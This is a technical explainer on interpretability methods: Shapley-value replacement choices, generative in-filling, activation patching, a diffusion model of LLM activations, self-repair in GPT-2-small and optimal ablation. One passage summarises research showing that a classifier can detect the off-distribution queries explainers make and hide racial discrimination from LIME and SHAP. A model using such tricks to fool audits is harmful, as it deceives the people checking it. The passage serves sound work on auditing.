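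The effect doesn't require perfect correlation. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives a version in which x₂ matches x₁ with probability p. On the input (1, 1), the conditional value of x₂, the unused feature, is p/2 − 1/4, which is 0 when p is 0.5 and 0.2 when p is 0.9.

Janzing and colleagues think the question of what a model uses is causal. They distinguish a feature of the world, such as a person's actual income, from the number entered into the program. The entered numbers cause the program's output but not one another, so overwriting the number for x₂ leaves the number for x₁ unchanged, even if the two features are correlated in the world. Averaging the output after such an intervention gives exactly the marginal formula, and it requires no knowledge of how the features affect each other outside the computer.

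They also report simulations with linear models in which marginal values are closer to the correct attributions than conditional values are. This is weak evidence, because they define a feature's correct attribution as its coefficient times its distance from its mean. Marginal replacement computes that same quantity for a linear model, so only sampling error could make it less accurate than conditional replacement.

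Unused features can also get credit in real data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model on health-survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Body mass index still got credit under conditional replacement, and adding it to the list of features to explain made the other four look less important, even though the model was the same.

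Conditional replacement can also blur differences between features that the model does use. Chen and colleagues consider the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ on the input (1, 1, 1), with features that have mean 0 and variance 1. If the features are independent, both kinds of replacement give the values 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have correlation ρ, their conditional values are 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2, and both approach 2.5 as ρ approaches 1. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) cites a similar demonstration as a known weakness of conditional replacement.

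### The case for staying on the data

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) defend conditional replacement in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, and they consider it a merit that the method can't distinguish the two toy scorers. When features are tightly related, some expressions equal zero on all real data, so a model can include such an expression without changing its output on that data. In the toy, door × (1 − key) is zero for every training plan, and adding 58 times this expression to the first scorer produces the second. Frye and colleagues argue that an explanation shouldn't depend on which of these equivalent formulas training happened to produce.

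They demonstrate the danger on US census records. They trained a network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 from 13 features, including sex. Then they trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when only the entry for sex changed. The retrained network was as accurate as the original and made the same predictions on 98.5% of the data. The marginal value of sex fell to zero, while its conditional value stayed much the same. An auditor who relied on the marginal value would conclude that the network had stopped treating men and women differently, even though nearly all its decisions were unchanged.

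A defender of marginal replacement can answer that the zero is accurate, since the second network hardly responds to the entry for sex. The network's decisions still track sex because other features act as proxies. Conditional replacement detects this dependence, but it gives credit to sex whenever sex is correlated with something the model uses. An auditor therefore can't tell from the credit alone whether the model is exploiting a proxy for sex or using a legitimate predictor that happens to differ between the sexes. Chen and colleagues note that an auditor could also find proxies by checking the correlations directly.

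Deliberate evasion is a more serious problem for marginal replacement. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) found that a model can discriminate on real data and still look harmless to explainers that query it off-distribution. One classifier judged defendants by race alone on real criminal-justice records but ignored race on the artificial records that explainers generate. LIME then ranked an irrelevant feature above race for every test record, and SHAP no longer ranked race first for 84% of them. The version built to fool SHAP agreed with the openly biased classifier on only 91% of test records.

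This kind of evasion depends on distinguishing artificial records from real ones. In-fills from an exact generator would be indistinguishable from real records, but those from an imperfect generator might still be recognisable. However, if someone builds a model that misbehaves only on inputs unlike the training data, explanations based on conditional replacement will not show it.

Marginal replacement can also mislead when nobody is trying to hide anything. Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 data points with 20 readings each. In 99% of the points, all 20 readings were noisy copies of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the first five readings were copies of the opposite value. An outlier detector classified every point correctly, and a good explanation of an outlier should give those five readings the five largest Shapley values. Marginal replacement failed this test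 for about a quarter of outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Conditional replacement failed far less often.

The failures arise because marginal replacement mixes readings near 0 with readings near 1, which creates new outliers. The detector does flag these mixtures, so the marginal values describe the detector accurately, but they don't explain why it flagged this particular point. Frye and colleagues sampled directly from the known true distribution, so the test shows conditional replacement at its best, with no generator error.

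### Explaining the model or explaining the data

Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on what the user wants to explain. They describe marginal values as "true to the model" and conditional values as "true to the data".

The first is a person who has been refused a loan and wants to know what to change. Chen and colleagues trained a model on records from a lending website to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them with their average values, in that order. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking. For a linear model, though, a feature's marginal value is exactly how much the prediction changes when that feature is set to its average. The marginal ranking was therefore bound to do at least as well, so the experiment illustrates their point but doesn't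 test it.

The second example is a biologist looking for genes that affect the response to a drug. Chen and colleagues took real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted Lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did, because they spread the credit across the group. But marginal values gave the same benefit when combined with Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads its weights across correlated genes. Fitting Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

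This division seems right, but "true to the model" can still mean different things. Janzing and colleagues intervene on the numbers entered into the program. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead intervenes on the features in the world and lets the consequences follow. The results match marginal values if the correlation between two features comes from a common cause, and conditional values if the features influence each other in a cycle. If having the key allows the toy agent to open the door, this approach still needs the score of (0, 1), because forcing the door open doesn't give the agent a key.

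Tools and studies also differ in which replacement they use. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used tool for models built from decision trees, default to marginal replacement. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) mainly uses conditional replacement. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated a third version the clearest, even though it draws each missing feature separately and so produces even more impossible combinations than marginal replacement does.

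### When the generator is wrong

So far, the conditional distribution has been known or simple. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) names the difficulty of estimating it as a disadvantage of conditional replacement. With a learned generator, the attribution also includes the generator's errors. The toy shows how large their effect can be:

| Generator's behaviour on the plan (1, 1) | Removed | Exact drop | Drop obtained |
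| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves out the key in 2% of in-fills | key | 0 | 1.2 |
| Always fills in an open door, missing the rarer shut one | door | 1.45 | 0 |
| Learned from plans where half of key-holders have the door shut | door | 1.45 | 4 |

The first row uses the scorer with f(0, 1) = −50. Even a small share of impossible in-fills brings the arbitrary −50 back into the result. With the second scorer, the same generator would give a drop of only 0.04. The generator in the third row may be an excellent model of its own training data, but the attribution describes plans that were rare in this scorer's training data.

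A common complaint about in-filling is that it restores the object that was removed, which a generator can do without error. When Agarwal and Nguyen covered part of a freight car, their inpainter completed the car, and the classifier's output fell less than it did with a grey square. An exact generator would often do the same, because the visible part of a freight car is good evidence for the rest. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) notes more generally that even a perfect inpainter adds information about the class to the image. The generator is wrong only if it restores the object more or less often than the data warrant.

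Frye and colleagues measured a generator's error against a known answer, using survey data with ten yes/no questions about drug use, few enough to estimate the conditional distributions by counting. For random subsets of the survey answers, they compared the estimated average output with the model's actual output on the full input. The squared error was 0.0634 with marginal replacement, 0.0536 with a variational autoencoder as the generator, and 0.0441 with a network trained to predict the average output directly. The smallest achievable error was 0.0436, so the generator removed only about half of the avoidable error, even with just ten binary features. The remainder corresponds to a typical error of about 0.1 in the estimated probability. On images of handwritten digits, the generator reduced the error from 0.0448 to 0.0257, but the smallest achievable error is unknown.

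For photographs, Chang and colleagues come close to a controlled test of changing only the generator. They ran FIDO on the same classifier and the same 50,000 images with each of their six fillings. They measured the error in predicting the object's bounding box and a "saliency metric", which is computed by cropping the image to the highlighted region and favours small crops that the classifier still recognises. Lower is better on both measures.

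| Filling | Box error | Saliency metric |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random colours | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Local average | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| Variational autoencoder | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| CA-GAN | 57.0% | −0.021 |

Switching from one neural generator to the other changed the box error by 6.8 percentage points, more than twice the 2.9-point difference between the mean colour and the autoencoder. So which generator is used can matter more than whether one is used instead of a crude filling. CA-GAN was the best of the six on one measure and the worst on the other. These figures are averages measured against outside standards, and they don't show how far the attributions for a given image moved, because two maps can score the same while highlighting different pixels.

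Other evidence on this is more limited. Agarwal and Nguyen tried a newer version of their inpainter and report, without giving numbers, that the overall results didn't change significantly. Both versions come from the same line of models, so they may share faults. Cohen and colleagues varied the shape of the masked regions instead of the generator. Their metric depended on masking whole patches, especially for convolutional networks, because Stable Diffusion handles scattered single pixels badly.

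Users of conditional Shapley values also have little warning when an estimate is poor. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* names two software packages that compute these values, and neither provides confidence intervals with established guarantees.

### What an exact generator would guarantee

If the generator drew from p(R | K) exactly, the model would run only on inputs that the data could have produced. The averaged output would also be the best estimate, in squared error, that the kept features alone can give of the model's output on the full input. If the model's probabilities were also correct, this average would equal the true probability of the class given those features.

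Frye and colleagues checked this last property on the drug survey. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten questions and measured how much accuracy each question added. The results agreed with the conditional Shapley values of a single model trained on all ten. So the conditional values of an accurate model show which features predict the outcome, and any equally accurate model would have roughly the same values.

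Even an exact generator doesn't remove spoofing from individual in-fills. In Li and Janson's two-input classifier, half of the in-fills for the decisive component would come from the other input and make the classifier certain of the wrong label, which gives an infinite loss. Averaging the outputs before computing the loss keeps it finite, but averaging the losses of the separate in-fills doesn't, so the guarantee covers only the average output.

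A model can use a feature even when removing it produces a drop of zero. In the example f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, if only x₁ is removed, an exact generator restores it from x₂ every time. The output never changes, so x₁ gets an attribution of zero even though it is the only feature the model uses.

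## Can a model's internal activations be filled in the same way?

Photographs and sentences rarely contain exact duplicates like x₁ and x₂ in the last example, but near-complete redundancy is typical inside a network, because the other neurons in a layer nearly determine each neuron's value.

The conditional distribution p(R | K) is therefore a narrow spike around the value the researcher removed. Suppose a neuron's neighbours predict its value with a typical error of 0.01. A draw from the conditional distribution typically differs from the original by about 0.014, so the model's output hardly changes, and the neuron gets an attribution of nearly zero whether or not later layers rely on it. Keeping more of the state narrows the distribution further. Every activation is a function of the model's input, so given the input or the layers below, only one value is possible.

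A researcher can widen the distribution by removing more at once, such as every neuron that carries the same information, but the result then describes the group rather than the single neuron.

Almost any value other than the original is off-distribution, so Li and Janson conclude that the idea of an off-distribution problem often makes no sense for internal components. They judge a replacement value by spoofing instead, and they think counterfactual ablation is popular because it limits spoofing. It takes the replacement value from a matched input that shares most of its words with the original, so the value seldom contradicts the rest of the state.

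Distance can distinguish a state very close to a natural one from a state far away, which probability alone can't do. Grant and colleagues used distance to study how far common interventions push activations.

### Mixing two natural states

Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius r around a centre c. One activation lies at c + (r, 0), on the right-hand edge, and another at c + (0, r), on the top edge. An intervention that takes the first coordinate from one and the second from the other produces c + (r, r). This point is √(r² + r²) = r√2 from the centre, about 41% further out than the edge of the disc, although each of its coordinates occurs in a natural activation. If the activations are spread evenly over the disc, only about 9% of random pairs give a state outside it, but trying enough pairs will produce one.

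Grant and colleagues prove more generally that mixing coordinates from states in a set is guaranteed to produce another state in the set only if the set contains every combination of the values its coordinates can take. They build an arbitrary combination one coordinate at a time, starting from a state with the desired first value, then copying in the second value from a state that has it, and so on. If every step stays in the set, the finished combination is in it too. Among convex sets (those without dents or holes), only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition.

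The toy scorer's training plans fail this condition because they don't include (0, 1), the plan produced by copying the key from (0, 0) into (1, 1). The activations of a layer whose neurons nearly determine one another are much further from forming a box.

To see whether this happens in practice, Grant and colleagues examined three methods on language models:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations in two conditions.
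- A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a combination of a few learned features and then reconstructs it.
- Distributed alignment search learns new coordinates in which one group should represent one variable of a hypothesised algorithm, and swaps that group between inputs.

Grant and colleagues measured divergence with the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance the points of one sample must move to turn it into another. For all three methods, the altered activations lay further from natural ones than a second natural sample did. Even mean-difference patching diverged, although it moves activations along a single direction and reliably produces the intended behaviour. They add that this doesn't make the methods invalid, because the distance doesn't measure whether the later layers respond to the difference.

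### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues consider divergence harmless if it doesn't change the computation under study. Suppose that later layers use only the sign of one group of activations. This group takes small positive values on some inputs and large positive values on others, and a second group varies with it. Swapping small values into a state where the second group has the values that normally accompany large ones creates a combination that the model never produced. The output stays the same because the sign hasn't changed.

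Pernicious divergence activates a pathway that is inactive in natural states. Grant and colleagues give the example of a network that feeds four numbers into three hidden units and sums the units' outputs, where a positive total means class A. Each class has two natural states. Mean-difference patching is meant to turn each class B state into a class A state by adding the difference between the class averages.

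| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patched states count as A, but the first does so entirely because of unit 3, which is inactive in every natural state. A researcher who looked only at the output would think the intervention had found what distinguishes the classes, and would credit the network with a mechanism it never uses.

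To confirm this, Grant and colleagues project the patched state onto the nearest mixture of the two natural A states. Unit 3 then switches off and the total returns to 0. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the nearest mixture is the exact midpoint between the two A states, which is the only mixture with a total of 0. Any uneven mixture still counts as A. The example also shows that the average of natural states can behave unlike any of them, which is a reason to be cautious about mean ablation.

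Some damage appears only in certain contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a context value and a third class, C. The first patched B state still gives A when the context value is below 0.75. Just above 0.75 it gives C, which no natural state does at such a low context value. An experiment that used only context values below 0.75 would not reveal this problem.

One approximate check for whether a divergence is harmless finds the natural states closest to the altered one, fits a flat surface through them and takes the part of the altered state that lies off that surface. If adding this part to many natural states never changes the output, the check classes the divergence as harmless. But it can miss effects that appear only in contexts outside the test set.

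### The Counterfactual Latent loss

Grant and colleagues also tried to reduce the divergence directly. Distributed alignment search normally trains its coordinates only to make the model behave as the hypothesised algorithm predicts. The Counterfactual Latent loss, from earlier work by Grant, adds a target for the activation itself. If a swap should produce a state in which one variable has the value u and another the value w, the target h* is the average of natural activations with those two values. The loss for an altered activation ĥ is

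½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*)

which is smallest when ĥ has the same length and direction as the target.

On a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, giving this loss a small weight reduced the divergence without lowering the accuracy of the swaps. A synthetic task with ten classes gave a clearer measurement. Training on behaviour alone left an earth mover's distance of 0.032 along the relevant coordinates, and training on a version of the loss restricted to those coordinates lowered it to 0.007. Accuracy was almost perfect either way, at 0.9988 and 0.997.

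The new loss gave higher accuracy when Grant and colleagues learned the coordinates on one cluster of classes and tested them on another. Across 30 training runs, larger divergence was associated with lower accuracy and accounted for 73% of its variation. The fitted slope is shallow, though, and reducing the distance by 0.025 corresponds to an accuracy gain of only about 0.9 percentage points.

This loss is hard to apply to ablation because it needs natural activations that show what the altered state should look like. For a swap, these come from inputs where the variable has the new value. Ablation is meant to produce a state in which the variable is unknown, and there may be no inputs that produce such a state. Grant and colleagues also caution that a smaller divergence reduces the risk of activating a hidden pathway but doesn't eliminate it.

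### A generative model of activations

Diffusion models, which turn random noise into realistic samples, can correct an altered activation without a specified target. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained one on language model activations and called it the Generative Latent Prior (GLP).

Training takes a real activation z₀ and random noise ε and mixes them in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

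z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tε

The GLP learns to predict ε − z₀, the direction from the activation to the noise. To generate a new activation, it starts from pure noise (t = 1) and takes many small steps in the opposite direction. To correct an edited activation, Luo and colleagues start partway, mixing the activation with an equal proportion of noise (t = 0.5) and then denoising it in 20 steps. The noise blurs unnatural-looking details, and the GLP replaces them with plausible ones.

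The training data were one billion activations from the middle layer of Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, collected as the models processed web text. The largest GLP for the smaller Llama has 3.3 billion parameters, more than the Llama itself. The longest training run took 5.6 days on one A100 GPU.

People can't tell whether an activation is realistic by looking at it, so Luo and colleagues compared 50,000 generated activations with real ones using the Fréchet distance, which measures how far apart the means and covariances of two samples are. Two samples of real activations also differ a little by chance, and that difference is the lowest distance generated activations can be expected to reach.

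| Llama model | Floor | Largest GLP | Sparse autoencoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion parameters | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.99 |
| 8 billion parameters | 2.60 | 5.93 | 6.91 |

The comparison gives the autoencoder an advantage because it reconstructs real activations, while the GLP starts from pure noise. The GLP still comes close to the floor on the smaller Llama, but on the larger one its excess over the floor is 3.33, about three quarters of the autoencoder's 4.31, which leaves much more room for improvement. Means and covariances can also match even when the generated activations break more complicated relations between neurons. Luo and colleagues describe the samples as nearly indistinguishable from real activations when plotted along their two main directions of variation, but so are the autoencoder's reconstructions.

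In a more demanding test, Luo and colleagues added noise to real activations at t = 0.5, denoised them and put the results back into the language model at every ordinary position in a text. This raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama's prediction loss by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for the autoencoder's reconstructions. They suspect the autoencoder did worse because its output is further from natural activations. It may also have lost more information, and the loss doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

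The main application is steering, in which a researcher adds a direction for some concept to the activations so that the model's text expresses it. Strong steering often makes the model repeat itself. Luo and colleagues found that denoising the steered activations gave a better balance between expressing the concept and writing fluently. This held for 500 autoencoder features, three character traits (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating) and positive sentiment. A language model graded the outputs, but the improvement also held in a larger sentiment test with a dedicated classifier. The improvement was greatest when the steering vector was at least as long as a typical activation. Larger or longer-trained GLPs did better.

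For the evil trait, for example, steering at strength 3.0 with denoising produced text as fluent as steering at 2.0 without it. Some of the extra strength may only offset what the denoising removes. But the text also showed the traits more strongly at equal fluency, so the GLP does more than weaken the steering.

The GLP processes each token position separately. It can make an activation typical by itself, but the result could still be inconsistent with the rest of the sentence.

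### Does denoising put the removed information back?

Denoising should preserve what steering adds, but it should not restore what ablation removes. The GLP's training leads it to fill in an unusual gap as if it were an error. If the missing part can be inferred from the rest of the activation, the most plausible value to fill in is the original one.

Consider a layer of 100 neurons that all have the same value s, which varies between inputs with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On one input s is 2, and a researcher sets one neuron to zero. If we apply the GLP's sampling rule with a perfect denoiser, all 100 neurons agree again afterwards, because no other state is natural. The value they agree on depends on the noise level:

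| Noise level t | Average value after denoising | Standard deviation across noise draws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Near 0 | 1.98 | Near 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.97 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 1.47 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.99 |

At the noise level that Luo and colleagues use, the ablated neuron returns to almost exactly its old value. Only extreme noise prevents this, but it also removes the information in the other 99 neurons. At t = 0.99, the result is close to a random natural state, as if the researcher had resampled the entire layer.

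If the researcher instead sets all 100 neurons to zero, the denoised value at t = 0.5 is 0 on average, because nothing in the layer reveals the old value. The danger therefore depends on how much of the information the researcher has removed. In a real network, related concepts also carry information about the removed one, so an activation without the direction for "Rome" may still indicate that the text is about an Italian capital.

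The low prediction loss in the substitution test shows that the GLP can recover most of what the language model needs from a half-noised activation. This is encouraging for steering, but in ablation the GLP could use the same ability to reconstruct the value that was meant to be removed.

A researcher could detect restoration by recording the component's value before ablation and after denoising, over many inputs. After a total ablation, the correlation with the original value is zero. If denoising produces a positive correlation, it has restored information. The researcher could also overwrite the component with its value from another random input and check whether the denoised value follows the original or the replacement. The researcher should also denoise intact activations and measure the change in output, since denoising alone does some damage.

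Training a classifier to read the removed information from the whole denoised activation would be less informative. The GLP receives only the ablated activation and random noise, so it can't add information about the original that wasn't already in the ablated activation. It moves that information back to where the later layers read it.

Luo and colleagues evaluate the GLP on reconstruction, steering and probing (reading concepts from activations), but not on ablation. To improve steering, they propose giving the GLP the original activation as an extra input, which would preserve more detail. In an ablation, this would give the GLP the value that was removed. They also suggest that the GLP's loss on an activation might indicate how unusual the activation is. This seems safer for ablation, since a researcher could use the loss to compare replacement values without altering any of them.

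### Self-repair

Later parts of a model can compensate for an ablated value even if nothing restores it at the point of ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) described this self-repair in language models. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies it in GPT-2-small, where researchers have mapped the circuit for one grammatical task in detail.

The task is to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads, the primary name movers, help the model write "Mary". Eight other heads are known backups. Gong and colleagues measured the margin, the model's raw score for the correct name minus its raw score for the other name. Removing all three primary heads lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

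To check that the backups were responsible, Gong and colleagues removed the primary heads again but held the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The margin then fell by a further 0.57. Removing the primary heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

Ablating one head at a time therefore underestimates the importance of both kinds, because the backups compensate when a primary head is removed, and removing a backup has little effect while the primary heads still work. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by the effect of removing each one alone, and this ranking picked out the known backups with an area under the ROC curve of 0.603. That is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5.

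A better replacement value can't solve this, as Gong and colleagues' own theoretical example makes clear. Its output is

base + [q + (1 − q)b]w

where w is the contribution that the task needs, b is the backup's activation, and q is 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are missing. With q = 1, b drops out of the formula. Replacing it with zero, a mean, a generated value or an optimised constant has no effect on the output. With q = 0 and b at its normal value of 1, the backup supplies all of w, so removing the primary heads has no effect either.

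Li and Janson think a model is unlikely to have many dormant mechanisms for a complex task, because such redundancy wastes computation. The backups in GPT-2-small already contribute 0.57 in the intact model, so they aren't strictly dormant. But they show that redundancy can hide most of a component's contribution even in a small network.

Gong and colleagues ablate each candidate head twice, once with the primary heads present and once with them removed, and rank the candidates by how much the effect grows. This raised the score from 0.603 to 0.941. Removing other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage at similar depths, gave an average score of only 0.40, so the improvement depends on which heads are removed. The evidence is weaker for other mechanisms, where the growth in effect agreed in direction with separately measured repair in 11 of 12 cases but the average rank correlation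 was only 0.123. The researcher also has to know the primary heads in advance.

Holding the backups at their intact outputs prevents the compensation, but it brings back the off-distribution problem. The later layers then receive backup outputs computed while the primary heads were working, even though those heads have been removed. The model might never produce this combination by itself, so some of the extra fall of 0.57 could come from the combination rather than the lost compensation. Gong and colleagues' control with eight random heads, which lowered the margin by 0.27 on average with a spread of 0.37, does not rule this out.

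## How is an optimal replacement constant found, and has it held up?

In optimal ablation, a researcher searches for the constant that changes the model's outputs least and inserts it in place of the component on every input, without trying to make it look like a natural activation. Unlike a denoised activation, the constant can't bring back the value that the researcher removed, because it is the same for every input.

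Li and Janson, who proposed the method, ask how well a model could have performed a task without a given component. They keep the rest of the model fixed and consider only total ablations, whose replacement values carry no information about the input. Among these, they choose the one that does the least damage, since any damage beyond that minimum must be spoofing.

Write g(a) for the average loss when component A has the value a on every input:

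g(a) = E[ L( M(X; A = a), M(X) ) ]

Here X is a random input from the task's dataset, and L measures how far the ablated output is from the intact one. The optimal constant a* minimizes g(a), and g(a*) is the optimal ablation loss gap. Li and Janson compare the ablated output with the intact model's output rather than the correct answer. Some parts of a model may make it worse at a particular task, and removing them would make the ablated model look better than the intact one if outputs were compared with the correct answer.

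### Why no total ablation does less damage

Suppose a total ablation replaces A with a random value V. Consider only the cases in which V equals some value a. Because V is independent of the input, the inputs in those cases have the same distribution as before, so their average loss is g(a). Averaging over all values of V gives a loss gap of E[g(V)]. An average can't be lower than the smallest value that goes into it, so

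E[g(V)] ≥ g(a*)

Zero and mean ablation hold V constant, while resample ablation draws it from the component's natural values. For the toy scorer's key, g(0) is 1620.4 and g(1) is 1.8. A random training plan lacks the key 45% of the time, so the resampling error is 0.45 × 1620.4 + 0.55 × 1.8 = 730.2, as found earlier.

The proof depends on independence, so it doesn't cover counterfactual ablation or generative in-filling. In-filling the key gave an average squared error of 0.65, lower than any constant can achieve.

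### The best constant for the toy key

For the key, the average squared error is

g(a) = 1620.4(1 − a)² + 1.8a²

The first term comes from the plans with a key and the second from the plans (0, 0), which have none. The error is smallest at a* = 1620.4/1622.2, or about 0.999, where it is 1.80, compared with 328.7 for the mean.

| Plan (key, door open) | Intact score | Key set to mean, 0.55 | Key set to optimum, 0.999 |
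| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | 10 | −17 | 9.93 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1.10 | 2.00 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1.10 | 2.00 |

Li and Janson expect an optimal constant to convey a lack of information or a compromise between many possible inputs. This constant instead makes the scorer treat every plan as having the key, which is true of 55% of plans. The (0, 0) plans wrongly gain 2 points and account for 99.9% of the remaining error.

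Only 0.33 of that error is unavoidable without the key, and the other 1.47 comes from giving the scorer false information. Someone who knew only whether the door was open could predict a score of 10 for open doors and 0.36 for shut ones, with an average squared error of 0.33.

Li and Janson acknowledge that some spoofing can remain, because a component that normally carries strong, exact information may have no value that conveys uncertainty. In their two-input classifier, replacing the component with a constant that produced the output (0.5, 0.5) would measure the effect of deletion exactly. If every possible value makes the classifier certain of one input or the other, no such constant exists and the loss stays infinite.

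The arbitrary score of −50 for the plan (0, 1) also still affects the result. It no longer appears in the outputs, but it is the reason that a* lies so close to 1. The constant moves when that score changes:

| Score of (0, 1) | Optimal constant | Optimal error | Error with zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −50 | 0.999 | 1.80 | 1620.4 |
| 8 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.4 |

The error varies by a factor of about five with the optimal constant and about 4,000 with zero ablation. So the optimal constant greatly reduces the influence of untrained behaviour but does not remove it.

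In the middle row, the optimal constant is the mean. Li and Janson show that this is true under squared error whenever the output is linear in the component and the slope is unrelated to the component's value. If the score for (0, 1) is 8, a key adds 2 points whether the door is open or shut. If that score is −50 instead, a key adds 60 points behind an open door and 2 behind a shut one, and mean ablation does badly.

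### Finding the constant in a network

A real component may have hundreds of dimensions, and there is no formula for the best constant. Li and Janson start from the component's mean on the task and improve it by stochastic gradient descent, keeping the model's weights frozen. At each step, they run a small batch of inputs with the current constant in place, work out which change to the constant would lower the loss, and move it slightly in that direction.

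For the toy key, with all the plans in each batch and a step size of 0.0002, three steps move the constant from 0.55 to 0.84, 0.94 and then 0.98. The error falls from 328.7 to 42.1, 6.8 and then 2.4. In a deep network, gradient descent may stop short of the best value. The inequality above holds for the exact optimum, so the gap measured with a fitted constant is only an upper bound on the optimal gap, apart from sampling error.

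A language model's component has a value at each word position. When Li and Janson ablated single components, they fitted a separate constant for each position up to the length of the shortest prompt, and one more for all later positions. For circuits, they used one constant for all positions. They left the first position unchanged because it holds a padding token that is the same in every prompt.

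The optimal constant can change with the dataset, the loss and the set of ablated components. If the dataset includes only plans with a shut door, the best constant for the toy key drops from 0.999 to 0.18. If the loss is instead changed from squared to absolute error, the best constant is exactly 1. If a researcher also ablates the door by fixing it open, every plan gets the same score. The best such score is the average, 4.7, which requires a key value of 0.912. Keeping the key at 0.999 would more than double the error, from 23.3 to 50.7.

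The optimal constant depends on the dataset by design, because Li and Janson want to know how important a component is for a chosen task. It also depends on which other components are ablated, and this causes a practical problem. Each candidate circuit leaves a different set of components to ablate, so it needs its own constants, and search methods that try thousands of candidates can't refit them each time.

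Li and Janson therefore search for the circuit and its constants together, using a method they call uniform gradient sampling. Each connection between components has an adjustable probability θ of belonging to the circuit. At every step, the method draws a coefficient α for each connection, and the receiving component gets

αA(x) + (1 − α)a

in place of A(x). Most draws are 1, which keeps the connection, or 0, which replaces it with the constant. The rest fall in between, and these show whether keeping more of the connection would reduce the loss. The method adjusts θ accordingly, with a penalty for large circuits.

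The same pass also updates the constants, but only through connections where α is 0. Otherwise they would drift towards values that work well when mixed with the original activation. The final circuit consists of the connections with θ above 0.5. Li and Janson then discard the constants from the search and fit new ones for this circuit, starting again from the means and running 10,000 batches.

### Single components and circuits

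The main test used GPT-2-small and the indirect-object task, in which the model must finish a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. Li and Janson ablated each of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward layers in turn. For counterfactual ablation, they replaced the names in the prompt with other random names.

| Replacement | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this one (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
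| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, two thirds of the damage from mean ablation and almost nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation come from spoofing, since the optimal constant avoids that damage while carrying no more information. This is the best evidence for the method because it follows from the proof and doesn't require knowing the component's true importance.

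The rank correlations are harder to interpret. Li and Janson consider counterfactual ablation the best of the earlier measures, and optimal ablation ranks the components most similarly to it. The median component has nearly the same gap under both methods, but the average gap is more than eight times as large under counterfactual ablation, so a few components must have far larger gaps there. A likely reason is spoofing, in which a head that normally carries a name delivers a wrong one.

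If the ordering also holds elsewhere, optimal ablation gives a ranking close to the counterfactual one on tasks that have no good matched inputs. Li and Janson give the example of comparing "Paris is a city in the country of" with the same prompt with "not" added. The extra word shifts all the later words by one position, so copying activations from one prompt to the other puts most of them in the wrong place. Using the same constant at every position avoids this problem.

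In the circuit experiments, Li and Janson divided GPT-2-small into 32,491 connections and searched for good circuits under each type of ablation. At 1,000 connections, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a loss gap 88% lower than under resampling, 62% lower than under the mean and 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation. The proof doesn't guarantee these results, because Li and Janson used a single constant for all word positions, while the means and the resampled values could differ between positions, and counterfactual values can also carry information about the input.

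Li and Janson also looked at circuits that researchers had worked out by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a gap only 29% lower than the manual one on the indirect-object task, and 42% lower on a task that requires completing a range of years with a later year. Under the other ablations, the search found smaller circuits than the manual ones, with gaps 70% to 85% lower. Li and Janson take this as support for their measure, assuming that the manual circuits include the parts that matter.

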